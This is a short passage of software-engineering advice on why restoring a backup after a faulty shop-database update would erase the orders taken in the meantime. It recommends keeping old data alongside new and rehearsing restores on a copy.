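Even with a backup, this update is harder to reverse than it seems. If the shop takes 200 orders an hour and someone notices a fault after three hours, restoring the backup erases 600 orders, much as Waghmare and Sufi's undo erased the new row. It is safer to add the new data alongside the old and remove the old only after several days without trouble. The developer should also practise restoring the database on the copy, including the orders that arrived after the backup, instead of writing a refund test. That might take half a day, but they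 would have to do the same job under pressure if the update failed.
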